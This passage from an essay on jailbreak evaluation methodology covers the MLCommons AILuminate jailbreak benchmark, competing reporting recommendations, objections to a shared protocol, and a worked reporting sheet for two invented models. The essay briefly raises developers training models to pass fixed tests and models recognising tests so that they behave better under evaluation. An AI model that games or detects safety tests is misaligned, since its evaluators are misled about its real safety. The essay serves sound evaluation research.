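According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons is a nonprofit that grew out of a community for measuring computing speed, and its board includes academics and large and small companies. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which also develop models, co-authored the jailbreak benchmark.

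Version 0.5 of the benchmark introduced the comparison of plain and attacked requests. Version 0.7 was a classification of single-message attacks rather than a benchmark release. It has eight categories and 17 mechanisms, with rules that assign each attack to exactly one mechanism, so testers can report which kinds of attack a result covers. Version 1.0, from October 2026, includes at least one attack from each category but does not cover every mechanism.

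Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems with the same 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each system received the requests unaltered and then rewritten by known attacks. The same group of judge models assessed both sets of responses under a safety standard written for AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark. The standard covers whether a response presents the harm as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. Because the standard already existed, the team didn't write its own definition of harm to suit the attack study.

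The main score is the Resilience Gap,

RG = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

Across all systems, the share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 points under attack, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller systems, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average increase of about 21 points. If the overall figure weights each system equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

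A negative gap may mean that a system refuses because it recognises the attack. It may also mean that the system didn't understand the rewritten request, or that the judge made different errors on the two sets of responses. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help separate these explanations. If a system refuses those too, it has learned to reject the disguise, and its refusals are weak evidence of how it would handle a harmful request in a new disguise.

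The gap is also misleading on its own, so evaluators should report the rate of unsafe responses both with and without the attack. If an attack raises that rate from 2% to 12% for one system and from 30% to 35% for another, the second system has half the gap but gives almost three times as many unsafe responses under attack.

Maple and colleagues calibrated their judges against human labels and found that the judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. The error rate was still above the team's target, and the judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin of error would have accounted for the choice of prompts but not for the judges' mistakes. The team therefore decided not to publish each system's results by hazard or type of attack until it can include proper margins of error.

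This restraint seems right. For a system with a true rate of 20%, 24 independent prompts give a standard error of about 8 points. Using several attacks on each request adds responses but no new requests, so it only partly improves precision. The judges' errors also affect the overall gaps that MLCommons does publish for each system. The team dropped one of its 12 attacks from the results because the judges couldn't handle it.

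MLCommons measures how systems respond to a fixed list of known attacks, which suits a buyer comparing chat models. TamperBench adapts its attacks and measures how much damage a determined person could do with a downloaded model.

### What the published recommendations have in common

Beyer et al. and Chouldechova et al. both want papers to distinguish one-shot from any-of-K scores, describe the test fully, use prompts that really are harmful, and check whether the judge works on each model and attack. Beyer et al. are mainly concerned with noise and inconsistent practice, so they favour larger prompt sets, shared tools and common settings, whereas Chouldechova et al. are mainly concerned with whether two scores measure comparable things, so they want researchers to define the target quantity before choosing prompts or judges.

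Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several popular judges and reading a sample of responses by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's error rates on each model and each attack, and for a statistical correction where the rates differ. Using several judges shows how much the results depend on the judge but not which judge is right, so a hand-labelled sample from each model is still necessary.

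Both proposals include attack effort. Beyer and colleagues treat it as a budget to match, while Chouldechova and colleagues make it part of the attacker's conditions C. Only Beyer and colleagues make over-refusal a standard part of the report. Chouldechova and colleagues don't mention it in their four recommendations, but their framework could treat it as a second target quantity with its own prompts and success criteria.

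Both groups found that published papers often leave out information readers need. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their critique because existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Beyer and colleagues add that researchers avoid shared toolboxes because many are inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn, and that universities give little credit for maintaining them. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to set requirements for this field and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.

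### Objections to a common protocol

Developers can train a model to pass a fixed test. JailbreakBench makes this easier because it requires researchers to publish their attack prompts, though publication also lets anyone repeat a test. MLCommons instead keeps its exact attacks, rewritten prompts and judge instructions secret, so outsiders have to trust the results, or at least the auditors allowed to see the evidence. So far, one member organization has reviewed the attack code. Secrecy would be harder to keep when testing commercial services, because the tester has to send the prompts to the developer. It also protects only the exact wording, since the attacks come from published work and a developer can still train against the same types.

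Standardizing the judge can give every study the same bias. If every laboratory uses a judge that mistakes one model's style for harm, they will all rank that model too low on safety, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A shared judge does let researchers measure its errors once and then watch for changes. But those measurements go out of date when a new model writes differently, so people still need to check the judge on each new model.

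Cost is a more practical objection. TamperBench's main comparison involves eight tuned attacks, 21 models and 40 trials for each pair, or 6,720 runs, and *PandaGuard*'s benchmark used about 3 billion tokens. Few university groups can afford this. Beyer and colleagues accept that small tests are useful for trying out ideas, but argue that inconsistent small tests raise the total cost of research, because each later team has to rerun the earlier methods on its own prompts. They propose a small official subset for early work, which could fail if reviewers start accepting it for main claims too. Among the recommended practices, over-refusal tests and second judges need little computation, and publishing responses lets other groups judge them again without running the model.

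Beyer and colleagues also consider whether these proposals are necessary, since machine learning has often advanced despite poor measurements. Image generation improved rapidly while researchers criticized its standard metrics for bias and for disagreeing with human perception. Research on architectures has found that improvements developed on one dataset often carry over to others. But in work closer to safety, researchers spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures, and Beyer and colleagues blame the lack of progress partly on faulty tests that hid which defences worked.

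The objection is strongest for research over many years, where large improvements can show up despite a noisy metric, and much weaker for someone choosing between two models this month. A metric that reliably detects a 40-point improvement may still misrank two models that differ by five points.

A last objection is that models may come to recognise tests and behave better in them, in which case no protocol based on prompts and responses would be enough. Beyer and colleagues suggest that studying a model's internal workings could help. This would add evidence to a well-documented behavioural test, and the documentation would be no less useful.

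### A worked reporting sheet

Suppose that a laboratory compares two invented models, Alder and Birch, and publishes this record.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does one attempt with this attack obtain harmful help? |
| Prompts | 400 harmful requests in English, each checked against a written policy; 1,000 harmless requests |
| Format | Each developer's own template; the same system prompt for both; all tokens saved |
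| Weights and decoding | 16-bit weights; temperature 0.7 |
| Length | Full responses up to 4,096 tokens; under 1% reached the limit |
| Attack | One rewriting method with the same helper model and at most 20 queries per prompt; only the final response judged |
| First judge | Flags 120 of Alder's responses (30%) and 80 of Birch's (20%) |
| Second judge | Flags 92 of Alder's (23%) and 76 of Birch's (19%) |
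| People reading all responses flagged by the first judge | Confirm 84 of 120 for Alder and 72 of 80 for Birch |
| People reading 100 random unflagged responses per model | Find 2 harmful for Alder and 2 for Birch |
| Harmless requests refused | 30 by Alder (3%) and 90 by Birch (9%) |

The first judge's ten-point gap between Alder and Birch is more than three standard errors, but it shrinks to 2.8 points after people read the responses. For Alder, the 84 confirmed successes are 21% of the prompts. Successes in another 2% of the unflagged 70% add 1.4 points, for a total of 22.4%. The same calculation for Birch gives 18% plus 1.6 points, or 19.6%. The 95% interval for the corrected gap runs roughly from Alder being 3 points safer to Birch being 9 points safer. Pairing the prompts would probably narrow this interval somewhat.

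| Claim | Do the records support it? |
|---|---|
| The first judge flags Alder more often than Birch | Yes |
| Birch is safer than Alder against this attack | Not yet; the corrected gap could be chance |
| The two models are equally safe against this attack | No; a gap of 9 points is still possible |
| Birch refuses more harmless requests | Yes; the gap is more than five standard errors |
| Birch holds up better against someone who keeps trying | No; only one response per prompt was judged |
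| Birch's safety training is harder to remove | No; the laboratory didn't fine-tune either model |
| Birch is safer with a customer's own system prompt | No; the test used only one system prompt |

The laboratory would need about 3,300 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 points at the usual 5% significance level, even with perfect labels. A paired analysis would probably need fewer. Other researchers can easily apply a new judge or a stricter policy to the saved responses, but they would have to run both models again to test how well they withstand repeated attempts.
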